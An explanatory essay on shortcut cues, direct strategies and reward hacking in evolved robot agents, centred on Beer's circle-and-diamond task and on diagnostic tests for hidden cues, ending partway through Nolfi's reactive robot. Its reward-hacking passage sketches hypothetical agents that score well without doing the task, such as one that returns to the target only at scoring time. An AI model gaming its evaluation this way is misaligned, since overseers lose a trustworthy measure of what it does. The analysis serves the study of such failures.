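# Shortcut solutions in evolved robot agents, and what they imply for learned systems

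## What a shortcut is and what an internal representation is

In evolutionary robotics, a program modelled on natural selection finds the controller for a real or simulated robot, and the researcher only scores the robot's behaviour. The field took shape in the early 1990s, partly as engineering and partly as a way to study cognition in very small systems. The evolved agents often pass tests of recognition, categorisation or memory, and anyone who wants to rely on such an agent, or learn something from it, has to work out how it passes. Neural networks that learn from images or from demonstrations of a robot task pose the same problem, because their inner workings also come from a search rather than a designer.

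Randall Beer designed a task in which a simulated agent slides left and right beneath falling objects and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Fitzpatrick rebuilt the task and evolved several agents that did it well. All of them relied on the object's width, which worked because the diamonds happened to be wider than the circles.

### How an agent evolves

To use a genetic algorithm, the program that does the selecting, a researcher must first choose a way of writing a controller as a string of characters or numbers, called its genotype. The researcher also supplies a fitness function, a formula that turns an agent's behaviour over one or more trials into a single number. Cliff and Noble (1997), in *Knowledge-Based Vision and Simple Visual Machines*, describe the simplest version. The program fills a population with random genotypes, then builds, runs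 and scores the controller for each. In the selection step, genotypes with higher scores have a better chance of becoming parents. The program mixes the genotypes of two parents to make a child, then mutates the child by changing a few characters at random. When there are enough children, they replace the whole population, which completes one generation. The run ends after a set number of generations or when the scores level off. The details vary between studies. Fitzpatrick used mutation without mixing on a population of 100, and it took several thousand generations to get a fully competent agent.

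Nothing in this procedure looks inside the controller. Write the fitness of a controller c as

F(c) = (1/n) Σₖ f(bₖ(c)),

where bₖ(c) is the agent's movement in trial k and f is the score for that movement. The controller enters the formula only through the movements. If two controllers produce the same movements in all n trials, they have the same fitness whatever goes on inside them, and selection has no grounds for keeping one over the other. In Beer's task a controller that responds to width and a controller that responds to corners can tie exactly. Which of them turns up then depends on what the population can reach by small random changes, and width is presumably the easier thing to reach.

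The founders of the field saw this freedom as a virtue. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, argued that designing robot controllers by hand would soon become hopeless, because the number of possible interactions between modules grows much faster than the number of modules. They wrote that evolution needs no assumptions about how a behaviour is achieved, as long as the score covers that behaviour directly or by implication. They wanted the algorithm to work on low-level network parts, because a high-level programming language would bring in the designer's prejudices. They even suggested that nobody might need to analyse how the finished network works if one can judge how good its behaviour is, but the possibility of shortcuts is a reason to question that suggestion.

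Still, this freedom can help the researcher. In *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) evolved simulated robots with a few touch sensors and extremely coarse vision. The scores did not explicitly require the robots to use vision, but robust visual guidance evolved anyway. In a later survey, *Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues (2005) argue that this freedom makes the method scientifically useful, because it produces complete sensing-and-moving systems with "minimal (or controllable) prejudices" about how they ought to work.

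### The controller

Many of these agents have a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN) for a controller. This is a small network whose units change smoothly over time and can feed back on one another. Each unit i obeys

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(yⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ, with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here yᵢ is the unit's activation and τᵢ is its time constant; a unit with a large τᵢ changes slowly. The term −yᵢ pulls the activation towards zero, so it decays when the unit has no input. The sum is the total input from the units of the network. The function σ converts each activation into an output between 0 and 1. The bias θⱼ sets the activation at which that output passes one half, and the gain gⱼ sets how steeply it rises there. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength and sign of the connection from unit j to unit i. Iᵢ is the unit's sensor reading, and is zero for units without a sensor. The genotype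 is in effect a list of values for these parameters.

For questions about memory the important part is the feedback. Take a single unit connected to itself, with w = 8, g = 1, θ = −4 and no input. It is at rest when y = 8σ(y − 4), and this equation has three solutions, near 0.17, at 4 and near 7.83. The middle one is unstable, so the unit settles at the low value or the high one. A brief push from a sensor can move it from low to high, and there it stays after the sensor has gone quiet, which amounts to one bit of memory. (The steepest slope of σ is 1/4, so a self-connection can do this only if w times g is more than 4.)

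Internal state is anything in the controller that carries over from one moment to the next, as this bit does. A reactive agent has no internal state, so its action depends only on its present sensor readings. A CTRNN with short time constants and weak feedback is close to being reactive, while one with strong feedback can retain information about its past for a long time. Cliff and Noble list the ability to maintain internal state among the reasons for using these networks. So the choice of controller determines the mechanism about as little as the fitness function does.

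### The dispute over internal models

Researchers' expectations about what they would find inside evolved agents owed a lot to the theory of perception in David Marr's 1982 book *Vision*. For Marr, to see is "to know what is where by looking", and a brain that knows this must somehow represent it. He proposed that the visual system first extracts a sketch of the edges and other changes in intensity from the image. It then works out the orientation and rough depth of the visible surfaces relative to the viewer, and finally builds a three-dimensional model of the objects that no longer depends on where the viewer stands. Other processes can then use the model, for instance by matching it against a library of stored shapes. Marr's theory was partly motivated by patients with brain lesions who could not name an object or say what it was for, but clearly perceived its shape, even from odd angles.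 An engineer trained in this theory would split Beer's task into finding the object, recovering its outline, classifying the outline, and only then moving.

Valentino Braitenberg's *Vehicles* (1984) is a book of thought experiments about very simple machines. Smart (2020), in *Planet Braitenberg*, counts it as a milestone in the study of intelligent behaviour. In one experiment, a cart has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back. Each sensor is connected to the motor on the opposite side, so that more light makes that motor run faster. If there is a lamp to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel turns faster, and the cart swings left towards the lamp, speeding up as it gets closer. If the wires are uncrossed, the cart swings away and slows down. Onlookers will be tempted to call the first cart aggressive and the second timid.

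Cliff and Noble imagine hiding the wiring of both carts in a black box and showing the carts to a vision engineer. The engineer would quite probably guess that the box held a circuit that measures the two signals, compares them with reference values and issues commands accordingly. It actually contains two wires and two amplifiers. Braitenberg's moral, which Fitzpatrick takes up, was that inventing such a machine is much easier than working out its mechanism from its behaviour.

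Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a similar argument about real robots in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). He built controllers in layers, each running all the way from sensors to motors, and later layers could suppress or inhibit earlier ones. He argued against the expectation in traditional artificial intelligence that a robot needs an objective model of the world, with items that correspond one-to-one to things outside. A retrospective, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes his later remark that critics often took the paper to advocate no representation at all, which is a much stronger claim than rejecting that kind of model.

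Evolved agents seemed to offer a way to settle some of this by experiment, since nobody had built representations in or deliberately kept them out. As of 1997, Cliff and Noble knew of no analysis of an evolved visual agent that had found representations in the conventional sense of an inner description of the surroundings that the agent reasons with or acts upon. They acknowledged that most of the analysts already doubted that representations explain much, and so had an interest in not finding any. The tasks were also trivial by the standards of machine vision, though they were chosen with some care. Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer's later work, grants that such behaviours look, at least superficially, like good candidates for a traditional explanation. It would therefore be interesting if another kind of explanation fit better.

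Much of the disagreement is about what "representation" means. As a working definition, an internal representation is an internal state that stands in for a feature of the world and that the system uses to guide its actions. Some evolved agents meet loose definitions like this one but not stricter ones. Under any of these definitions, having internal state is not enough. Cliff and Noble describe a simulated robot, with two light sensors and a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), that moves to the centre of a circular room and stays there. The network has internal state, and some of its stable states correspond to particular situations, such as being at the centre. But it doesn't store a record of the view from the centre or compare such a record with the current view.

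### Shortcut cues, direct strategies and reward hacking

Someone who says an agent passed its test by cheating may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A shortcut cue is a feature that correlates with the intended one during training or selection, and that the system uses in its place. Width in Beer's task is an example. The term identifies which feature the behaviour depends on, but not the mechanism that uses it. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut also depends on what someone intended. Beer had speculated that the agents might distinguish "smooth" from "pointy" objects, and Fitzpatrick did not believe Beer had meant the objects' sizes to reveal the answer. If the task had been to sort wide objects from narrow ones, width would have been the right feature for the same agents to use.

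An agent has a direct strategy if it solves its task through the loop of sensing and moving, without an internal representation of the feature the task is about. Braitenberg's carts work like this. Any reactive agent that succeeds must have a direct strategy, because it has no internal state that could represent the feature. An agent with internal state can have a direct strategy too. The robot in the circular room has internal state but, on Cliff and Noble's analysis, no representation.

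Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, so the question is whether the agent does the task at all. Suppose nine in ten of Beer's falling objects had been circles, and fitness had been the share of correct responses. An agent that catches everything would score 90 per cent without telling the shapes apart, even by a poor cue.

An agent that uses a shortcut can also have an internal representation, but of the wrong cue. One of Fitzpatrick's agents had a neuron whose activation was high for a diamond and low for a circle, and somebody recording from it could have called it a diamond detector. Yet the agents evolved to Beer's specification all relied on width, so a wide enough circle would presumably have driven that neuron high as well. Fitzpatrick was reluctant to call it a representation without also finding something inside the agent that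 uses it. A clearer case would be a hypothetical task in which the object vanishes halfway down and the agent moves only afterwards. A self-connected unit like the one worked through above could go high for a wide object and stay high until the agent moves. That would be an internal representation on the working definition, but it would represent width instead of shape. Finding an internal representation inside an agent therefore doesn't prove that the agent does what its designer meant.

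A reactive agent can do the intended task without relying on a shortcut. The cart with the crossed wires has no memory and no model, but it can reach a lamp by following brightness, which is the intended feature when the task is to reach the lamp. The same cart would be using a shortcut cue if the task were to reach a charging station that happened to have a lamp on it.

The housefly, as described in *Vision*, combines an unreliable cue with a direct strategy. A few fast, rigid systems handle much of its visual control, and one of them steers the fly towards a small patch that moves against its background. This system sends the patch's angle and angular speed to the motor system, and the fly very probably has no explicit representation of the world around it. The built-in settings are suited to another fly a few inches away, so the fly occasionally wastes energy chasing a falling leaf or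 a distant elephant.

An agent can hack its reward with or without an internal representation, and any representation it uses may be of the intended feature or of a different one. The catch-everything agent needs only a very simple mechanism. But a robot whose job is to stay beside a target might be scored, to save computing time, only on its position in the last second of each trial. It could wander off, keep track of the time and the target's location, and come back just before the end. It would then represent the intended feature accurately without doing the task.

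Whether an agent is using a shortcut cue or reward hacking sometimes depends on how the task is stated. An agent that goes by width can sort circles from diamonds as long as they come in the original sizes, so it succeeds if the task was to sort those objects and fails if the task was to sort circles and diamonds in general. A workable rule is to call the behavior a shortcut cue if the agent did what the designer wanted under the conditions of selection, and reward hacking if it did not. By this rule, the width-measuring agents used a shortcut cue and the catch-everything agent was reward hacking.

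The remedies differ too. A shortcut cue causes failures when it no longer matches the intended feature, and the obvious repair is to select agents on objects where the two don't match. A direct strategy may need no repair, though it can break if the body, the speed of events or the surroundings change in a way that disrupts the loop. Reward hacking is already a failure during the test, but running more trials with the same fitness function will not expose it.

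## Beer's circle-and-diamond agent: building it and finding the cue it uses

Beer's task is a good place to learn how to spot a shortcut because it needs little computing power by today's standards, and because Fitzpatrick traced one agent's behaviour from the falling object through two of the agent's sensors to two of its neurons.

Beer introduced the task in *Toward the Evolution of Dynamical Neural Networks for Minimally Cognitive Behavior* (1996) and analysed a single evolved agent at length in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003). Gallagher and Beer's *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents* explains that "minimally cognitive behaviour" is Beer's phrase for the simplest behaviour that raises questions of interest to cognitive science. The abstract of Beer's talk *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents*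 ties that interest to how sophisticated the behaviour is and how far it is disconnected from what the agent senses at the moment. Sorting two shapes in plain view is not very disconnected from what the agent senses, but it looks like recognition, and this resemblance started an argument about what happens inside the agent.

### Building the agent

The world is a flat rectangle 400 units wide and 275 high, containing only the agent and one object. The object starts somewhere along the top and falls straight down. It is either a circle 30 units across or a diamond (a square standing on one corner) with edges 30 units long. The agent is a circle of diameter 30 that sits on the floor, always faces upwards, and can move only left and right. Seven straight rays fan out from its body, the outermost ones pointing 30 degrees to either side of the vertical. Each ray that hits the object gives the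 distance to it. Fitzpatrick took these values from Beer's 1996 paper. The simulation has no noise.

Each ray feeds one sensor neuron. All seven sensor neurons connect to all five interneurons, which sit between the sensors and the motors. The interneurons connect to one another, to themselves, and to both motor neurons. Every neuron follows the CTRNN equation from the previous section, but only the interneurons have feedback, so the sensor and motor neurons retain the effects of past inputs only briefly.

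Zednik (2011), in *Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, writes out the 2003 version of the model as sixteen equations. Fourteen describe the neurons. The other two describe movement, with x for the agent's horizontal position and y for the object's height:

dx/dt = 5[σ(s₁₃ + θ₁₃) − σ(s₁₄ + θ₁₄)] and dy/dt = −3.

Here s₁₃ and s₁₄ are the activations of the two motor neurons, and θ and σ are as in the CTRNN equation. When the two motor outputs are equal, the agent stands still. The object falls at a speed of 3, so a drop of 275 units takes about 92 units of time. The agent's top speed is 5, fast enough to cross the whole world in that time. It therefore has plenty of time for movements that only improve its view.

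The left and right halves of the network mirror each other, so the weight from the leftmost sensor to the leftmost interneuron, for instance, equals the weight from the rightmost sensor to the rightmost interneuron. This symmetry reduces the 70 connections to 36 independent weights, and it makes the agent's response to an object on its left the mirror image of its response to one on its right. Fitzpatrick points out that it also leaves the agent unable to move if the object falls from exactly overhead or outside the range of all the rays, because both motor neurons then receive the same input.

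Anyone rebuilding the agent also needs a fitness function. For a task with only objects to catch, Gallagher and Beer averaged the square of the horizontal distance between agent and object when the object arrived, and selected for a low average. With two kinds of object, the score has to reward closeness for one and distance for the other. A workable version gives 1 − d/D for a circle and d/D for a diamond, where d is the final horizontal distance, capped at D. The cap prevents an agent from making up for missed circles by moving to the far wall to avoid every diamond. An agent and a diamond at the same level touch when their centres are 15 + 21.2 = 36.2 units apart, so a cap of 45 leaves some clearance. With equal numbers of the two objects, an agent scores one half whether it catches everything perfectly or avoids everything.

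The evolutionary search is simple. Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer, in *May We Have Your Attention*, used the same kind of network and body for a related task in which an agent has to catch two falling circles one after the other. In each generation they copied the two best agents unchanged and made the other 98 by mutation, which added a step of random direction and normally distributed length to a parent's parameters. They ran this for 9,000 generations and simulated the network in time steps of 0.1. Because of the mirror symmetry, the evaluation trials can all start with the object on one side. Gallagher and Beer did this in their catching task, where six starting distances between 10 and 110 units were enough to produce agents that coped well with distances in between.

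Fitzpatrick's best-studied agent first moves towards the object, whatever it is, then either settles beneath it or moves away. It did this correctly from many starting positions, and he judged it fully competent.

An agent can score well overall and still have a specific weakness. The best agent that Goldenberg and colleagues evolved for the two-circle task scored 97 per cent and caught both circles in 99 per cent of 100,000 random trials. But it caught both only 20 per cent of the time when the faster circle overtook the slower one so far to the side that the agent could not have both in view. Only about one random trial in a thousand had this arrangement, so the failures hardly affected the average. A test object that the agent never encountered during selection affects the average even less.

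### When the agent commits itself

This agent's network is hard to analyse directly because it has five interneurons that all affect one another, and the rigorous mathematical treatment available in the 1990s covered CTRNNs with one or two neurons. Fitzpatrick therefore started with experiments on the agent's behaviour and used the results to decide where in the network to look.

In his first experiment, Beer started each trial with a circle or a diamond and swapped it for the other shape partway through the fall. He tried many different swap times and recorded how far from the object the agent ended up. If the swap came early, the agent responded to the new shape. If it came after a certain point, the agent kept behaving as it would have with the original shape, even when the object was in full view. So the shape matters only for a limited period, and afterwards the agent uses the rays only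 to steer towards the object or away from it.

This narrows the search for a cue to what the sensors receive during that period. It also rules out the idea that the agent keeps checking the shape and acts on the latest result.

### What distinguishes the objects

A diamond with edges of 30 is 30√2 = 42.4 units from corner to corner, so seen from below it is about 40% wider than the circle. Fitzpatrick separated width from shape with a cue-conflict test, in which the intended feature and the suspected shortcut cue point to different answers. He presented circles and diamonds of many sizes and again recorded the final distance. The agent avoided a circle 42.4 units wide and caught a diamond shrunk to a width of 30. It responded almost identically to circles and diamonds of the same width.

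Testing the full range of widths showed that the agent approached objects between about 20 and 30 units wide and avoided all others, including narrower ones. Its rule was therefore not "catch anything narrower than a diamond". Testing only two extra objects would not have revealed this. The agent had never encountered an object narrower than 30 units during selection, so selection had not shaped its response to one.

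Fitzpatrick concluded that the cue was horizontal extent or something very strongly correlated with it. He was right to be cautious, because the circles and diamonds were as tall as they were wide, so changing an object's width also changed its height and area. Flattened circles or stretched diamonds would have separated width from height. He instead separated them by working out which signals from the rays affected the choice.

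### From seven sensors to two

Fitzpatrick blinded one sensor at a time to identify which sensors matter, but found the results difficult to interpret. An agent without one of its sensors may fail because it can no longer tell the objects apart, or because it can no longer find the object or steer accurately beneath it.

Beer tested each sensor by giving it the readings it would have had from the opposite shape while the other six received the true ones, which is possible only in a simulation. This swap changes the outcome if the agent uses that sensor to decide between catching and fleeing, but does little if the agent uses it only to steer, because its readings are then nearly the same for both shapes. For an object that started on the agent's right, only two of the seven sensors made much difference, the rightmost and the one just left of centre. For an object that started on the left,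 it was the two sensors in the mirror-image positions.

During the sensitive period, a diamond activated the two sensors at overlapping times, while a circle left a distinct gap between the end of activity in one sensor and the start of activity in the other. For objects of intermediate width, the length of this gap correlated closely with the agent's behavior. Fitzpatrick then varied the gap artificially and could shift the agent's behavior anywhere from full attraction to full repulsion.

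He also removed the distance information, so each sensor gave only a high value or zero. The agent still made the same choices and was only slightly less efficient at catching. This is strong evidence against any cue that depends on how far away each part of the surface is, such as roundness or the sharpness of the bottom corner. An object's width affects when a steep ray starts and stops touching it much more than its height does, so the binary test and the artificial gaps together make width the best explanation.

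### How two rays can measure width

A simplified calculation shows why those two sensors are a sensible choice. Suppose all seven rays start from one point and are 10 degrees apart, and treat each object as a horizontal bar of width W at height h above that point. The ray just left of centre points 10 degrees to the left, so at height h it is 0.176h to the left of the agent's centre. The rightmost ray is 0.577h to the right. The distance between them is

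h(tan 10° + tan 30°) = 0.754h.

A bar can touch both rays at once only if W is at least 0.754h. For the diamond this means a height below 42.4/0.754, or about 56 units. For the circle it means a height below about 40. Between those heights a diamond can touch both rays together and a circle can't. (Allowing for the circle's real thickness, which a slanting ray meets a little beyond the edge of the bar, moves the lower limit from 40 up to about 43.)

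The agent still has to move to a position where the two shapes give different readings. At a height of 48, the two rays are 8.5 units to the left and 27.7 to the right. If the object's centre is 40 units to the right, both the circle and the diamond touch only the right ray, so their readings are the same once distance is removed. If the centre is 10 units to the right, the diamond stretches from −11.2 to 31.2 and touches both rays, while the circle stretches from −5 to 25 and touches neither.

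More generally, as the agent moves right beneath an object that started on its right, the object crosses the rightmost ray first and then the ray left of centre. With the height h held fixed, the agent travels 0.754h − W units after the object leaves the rightmost ray before it reaches the other. If this distance is negative, the two contacts overlap.

| Height h | Distance between the rays | Circle (W = 30) | Diamond (W = 42.4) |
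|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22.6 | overlap of 7.4 | overlap of 19.8 |
| 40 | 30.1 | gap of 0.1 | overlap of 12.3 |
| 48 | 36.2 | gap of 6.2 | overlap of 6.2 |
| 56 | 42.2 | gap of 12.2 | overlap of 0.2 |
| 70 | 52.8 | gap of 22.8 | gap of 10.3 |

A neuron that both sensors excite, with a threshold too high for either to reach alone, would turn this into a yes-or-no signal. Between 40 and 56, it would become active for a diamond and stay inactive for a circle, so the circuit could tell them apart without calculating a width.

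The table also shows that raising the object by about 16 units changes the gap as much as replacing a diamond with a circle does, so the agent could mistake one shape for the other. Fitzpatrick notes that an object's distance when the agent gets beneath it affects how wide it seems, but that the agent tolerates some error because the two widths are far apart. The agent therefore has to get beneath the object when it is at about the same height each time.

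Speed matters as well. If the agent moves sideways at v while the object falls at u, the gap lasts

(0.754h − W)/(v + 0.176u)

units of time, where h is the height at the moment the object leaves the rightmost ray. With u = 3, as in the 2003 model, a circle and a diamond differ by 2.2 time units when the agent moves at its top speed of 5, and by 8.1 when it moves at a speed of 1. A slow pass spreads the two cases further apart, which gives slow neurons a better chance of responding differently.

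The calculation does not reconstruct the heights in the real trial. Fitzpatrick's agent was sensitive between about steps 50 and 100, and his plots run to 300 steps. If the object fell steadily, it was still at least about 180 units up during those steps, where neither shape could touch both rays at once. The heights also depend on the angle of the fan. Goldenberg and colleagues spread the rays over only 30 degrees in total, and seven rays in that narrower fan would put the useful heights between 84 and 119. Lag in the sensor neurons would raise them further, because a neuron's activity fades gradually after its ray loses the object, so two neurons can be active together even if the object never touched both rays at once. None of this changes the difference between the shapes. At any height, the gap is 12.4 units of travel shorter for a diamond than for a circle, and the agent needs only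 a threshold somewhere between the two gaps, not necessarily at zero.

### From the sensors into the network

Fitzpatrick learned surprisingly little from recording the interneurons. Their activations looked much alike for circles and diamonds until late in the trial, when large differences appeared because the agent was either close to the object or far from it. Small differences appeared earlier, but they were present in every interneuron and all correlated with the object's width. This follows from the wiring, since every sensor feeds every interneuron and every interneuron feeds the others. A researcher recording from any one of these neurons could have correctly reported a width signal there, but the finding would have been almost useless.

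So Beer disturbed the neurons instead. He gave a single interneuron a small "kick", a brief change in activation, at a chosen time and looked at where the agent ended up. Kicks to three of the five interneurons had little effect at any time. The other two, the second from the left and the rightmost, also recovered from most kicks, but within one period a kick to either was enough to make the agent treat a diamond as a circle. This period matched the one he had found by swapping shapes. For an object on the other side, kicks to the mirror-image neurons had this effect.

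Swapping the shape changes the sensor input, while the kick leaves the outside world unchanged, so if both methods show the same sensitive period, it is unlikely to be a side effect of either. In dynamical systems terms, the network is close to a dividing line during that period, and a small push to either side grows into catching or fleeing. The difference between the two sensor signals normally provides the push. Whether the state of those two neurons represents the object is a separate question, and Fitzpatrick argued that it does not.

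### Taking the width away

Since every agent that evolved with Beer's object sizes told circles from diamonds by their width, Fitzpatrick made the two equally wide to test whether agents could tell them apart by shape alone.

The best agent ended up turning towards circles and away from diamonds, but not very reliably. It moved so that it was at a fixed distance from the object at a fixed time, then drifted closer or further away depending on small differences in the sensor readings. Geometry explains why these differences were small. Take a circle and a diamond that are both 30 units wide, with their centres at the same height, and a ray that points straight up. The ray travels the same distance to the lowest point of either shape. Away from the centre it travels further to the diamond, because the diamond's sides slope upwards more steeply, but the difference is never more than 6.2 units.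 If a sensor's reading falls evenly from 10 at contact to 0 at 205 units (the range in the two-circle task), that distance changes the reading by at most 0.3. An agent that relies on so small a difference has to bring the object to nearly the same place every time, because a small error in position changes the readings as much as the shape does.

The simulation also had no noise, which Fitzpatrick lists as a concern about the whole model. Random sensor variation would presumably harm this agent more than the one that measures width.

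Making all the circles and diamonds equally wide still allows a shortcut, because an agent can rely on one precise approach that would fail for any other size. Fitzpatrick thought it would be better to select agents using circles and diamonds of many sizes, but that made the problem too hard for his method and computing power. His limited success is therefore weak evidence that such an agent can't sort by shape. He cites earlier work by Brian Yamauchi and Beer in which evolved networks of this kind told shapes apart by combining readings over time.

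In a further variation, Beer used only circles, and the agent had to catch those that fell straight and avoid those that wriggled. An agent evolved that could do this, and it too moved in close before responding, which made the wriggle easier to detect. With so few rays, getting into a good position seems to help a great deal, whatever the cue is.

These results don't prove how Beer's own 1996 agent worked. Fitzpatrick thought it probably used width to tell the objects apart, as did all the agents he evolved, which had the same body, objects and kind of network. He also said his agent's strategy was qualitatively similar to the one Beer described, although it differed in detail. But two runs of a genetic algorithm can produce different solutions to the same task, so only testing the 1996 agent itself can settle the question.

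### Beer's analysis of the 2003 agent

The agent in Beer's 2003 paper came from another evolutionary run and moved in a more elaborate way. According to Zednik, it always scans the falling object by moving from side to side several times, and only then settles beneath it or off to one side. Gallagher and Beer describe similar behaviour in the 1996 agents, which "foveate" the object (bring it to the centre of their view) and scan it before catching or avoiding it. Scanning emerged during evolution without anyone asking for it, and it isn't apparent from the equations, so Beer set out to explain it.

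Beer treated the agent and its surroundings as two systems that continually change each other. In Zednik's account, the fourteen neuron equations form one system and the two movement equations form the other. The network sends motor neuron activations to the surroundings and receives the relative position of agent and object through the rays. Beer then asked separately how the object's position affects the agent's motion and how the agent's motion affects the object's position.

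Beer mapped how the object's position affects the agent's motion, once for circles and once for diamonds. Each map is made by holding the object still at each position relative to the agent and letting the network settle. The network reaches a steady sideways velocity, either towards the object or away from it (at some positions it can settle either way). The map shows where the network tends to drive the agent towards the object and where it tends to drive the agent away.

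In a real trial nothing is frozen, and the neurons need time to respond, so the agent's velocity lags behind the value on the map. Beer drew the agent's paths on top of the maps to show the effect of this lag. When a path enters a region that favours the opposite direction, the agent reverses if the path stays there long enough for the velocity to change sign, and overshoots if it doesn't. The side-to-side scanning is a sequence of these overshoots and reversals. The same process determines whether the agent catches or avoids the object, because the regions are laid out differently on the two maps.

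This is why the discrimination is hard to locate in any one part. The agent's behavior depends on how fast it enters each region of the map and where it came from, as well as on the map itself. With the same network but a different top speed, the agent could choose differently.

Beer also mapped how much each of four interneurons contributed to the agent's velocity at each position in circle trials. Added together, the four maps came close to the map for the whole agent, but they did not match it exactly because motor output is not a simple sum of interneuron outputs. He left out the fifth interneuron, which did not seem to play any significant part. All five look equally important in the wiring diagram, so inferring the mechanism from the diagram alone can mislead.

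The 2003 agent also seems to commit later than Fitzpatrick's. Beer found that it had not chosen, in the sense of committing irreversibly to one response, until very near the moment of action. Clark thinks this criterion is too narrow for human decisions. Until then, the agent can look as if it is about to catch an object and still avoid it. Fitzpatrick's agent was irreversibly committed by about step 100. Both results are based on roughly the same criterion, so the difference probably lies in the agents, and it shows how much two solutions to one task can vary.

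The sensor equations Zednik gives contain a shape parameter, α, so an experimenter can also present shapes between a circle and a diamond. Researchers who study human perception use similar series of sounds or colours to see whether responses change gradually or switch abruptly at a boundary. An abrupt switch would show that the agent sorts objects into two categories, but not which cue it uses. If the series ran from the 1996 circle to the 1996 diamond, the width would grow from 30 to 42.4 as the corners got sharper, so an agent that used only width could switch as abruptly as one that used the corners.

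The velocity maps have the same limitation. The maps for circles and diamonds will differ whether the network responds to corners or to width. The maps show how a difference in the sensor readings becomes a difference in behaviour, which Fitzpatrick never worked out in comparable detail. But finding which property of the object causes the difference also requires maps for a wide circle and a narrow diamond.

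In *Mind/body problems?*, a commentary on the 2003 paper, De Pinedo and Noble conclude from that paper that the agent contains no circle detector or diamond detector. They also argue that the plain description of what the agent does has to stay, because they doubt that anybody given only the equations would see that all the complexity served to catch circles and avoid diamonds. That is a fair point, but the plain description needs testing too, because it is based on what the agent was selected for. For Fitzpatrick's agents, "catches objects 20 to 30 units wide" would predict more of their behaviour than "catches circles".

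### The tests, in the order to run them

The steps below are ordered from least to most effort, and from the agent's behaviour to its network, so that each result leaves fewer things to try next.

1. **Measure the test objects.** List every property on which the two classes differ, including width, height, area and how long each stays in view. Anybody who had measured the diamonds from corner to corner would have suspected width before evolving a single agent. A difference on the list is only a suspect, though, and the list will leave out anything that nobody thought to measure. Differences that arise only when the agent moves are especially easy to overlook.

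2. **Score each kind of trial separately.** Vary the starting position, the speed and the object, and keep the scores apart. This can reveal a failure that an average conceals. It can't reveal a shortcut cue that is right in every kind of trial, so a full set of high scores is no reason to stop testing.

3. **Put the cues in conflict.** Vary the suspected cue over a wide range within each class and see which feature the behaviour follows. This is the most direct evidence about which feature matters, but it can't separate the suspected cue from any property that changes along with it. Extreme values can also mislead, because selection never shaped the agent's response to them.

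4. **Swap the object during the trial.** This shows when the cue has its effect. A late swap may fail for a purely mechanical reason. With the speeds in the 2003 model, an agent directly beneath a diamond needs at least 7.2 time units to get clear of it, and in that time the diamond falls 22 units. Any swap later than that comes too late for every agent, committed or not. A sudden swap also produces a jump in the readings that no ordinary trial contains. A good control is to swap a circle for an equally wide diamond, which should make no difference at any time if width is the cue.

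5. **Give one sensor the readings of the other object.** This picks out the inputs that carry the difference and leaves steering mostly intact. If two sensors carry the same information, however, changing either one alone may have no effect, and both will look unimportant. Testing them in pairs guards against this, at the price of more runs (21 pairs for seven sensors).

6. **Simplify the signal, then forge it.** Reduce the sensors to on and off, and vary the suspected signal by hand. If the behaviour survives the simplification, the agent didn't need the detail. If it follows the forged signal, that signal is enough to control it. An agent may respond to an artificial signal that it never meets in normal trials, so check that the signal also goes with behaviour when real objects produce it.

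7. **Disturb single neurons.** Kick one neuron at a time, at many different moments, to find where and when a small change alters the outcome. The size of the kick matters: too weak, and no neuron seems to count; too strong, and any neuron might. A neuron may also alter the outcome by upsetting the agent's steering. Recording without disturbing is the weaker method, since in a densely connected network almost everything correlates with the cue.

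8. **Evolve new agents without the cue.** Select on objects that vary in size, and repeat the run several times. Success shows that the same body and the same kind of network can manage without the shortcut. The new agents need the whole series of tests again, because they may have found another one. Failure is harder to interpret, since the task may be impossible for that body or the search may simply have been too short.

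## Telling objects apart by moving, without internal state

Beer's agents had feedback among their interneurons, so they could have stored information about the falling object. Stefano Nolfi, by contrast, evolved a robot whose controller can't store anything. In *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents*, Nolfi (2002) argued that agents of this kind can solve relatively complex tasks without any internal state.

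The robot is a Khepera, a round two-wheeled research robot about 5 cm across, whose infrared sensors detect objects up to about 5 cm away. It moves in a walled 60 by 35 cm arena containing one cylinder, and its fitness is the time it spends near the cylinder. As Nolfi explains in *Evolving Emergent Behaviours*, the sensors connect directly to two motor neurons, one for each wheel, with no intermediate neurons or feedback.

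### The wall and the cylinder

To an onlooker, the robot has to explore until it finds an object, work out whether it is a wall or the cylinder, and then leave or stay. Telling the two apart seems to be the hard part. To test how hard it is, Nolfi recorded the readings of six sensors at 20 distances and 180 orientations from each object, and trained ordinary neural networks to identify the object from a single reading. Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, report that networks without hidden neurons (neurons between input and output) classified 22% of the readings correctly, and networks with hidden neurons 35%.

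These figures make the problem look harder than it is. Random guessing would classify half the readings correctly, so presumably undecided outputs were counted as wrong. In many of the sampled positions, the object was also behind the robot, where it has no sensors, so no classifier could have succeeded. But the networks also failed at some positions very close to the object, so the readings for the two objects do overlap.

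The evolved robots did well anyway. Nolfi began with 100 random sets of connection weights and gave each robot five runs of 500 actions, counting the actions it spent within 8 cm of the cylinder. He made five randomly mutated copies of each of the 20 best and repeated this process for 100 generations. The simulation used the recorded readings of the real sensors, and Nolfi then tested the evolved controllers on a real Khepera.

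On average, controllers without hidden neurons scored higher than those with four or eight. Nolfi attributed this to the extra weights that hidden neurons add, which give the genetic algorithm a larger space to search. Pfeifer and Scheier instead took it as a sign that the robot tells objects apart through its movements rather than with an internal classifier. The result shows that the task doesn't need a hidden layer, but it fits both explanations.

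### Why the robot stays at one object and leaves the other

In every repetition of the experiment, the robots moved away from walls but hovered beside the cylinder, rocking back and forth and from side to side. Nolfi, in *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System*, reduces the controller to four rules:

- move forward when the front sensors detect nothing;
- move back when they detect something;
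- turn left when the right sensors detect something;
- turn right when the left sensors detect something.

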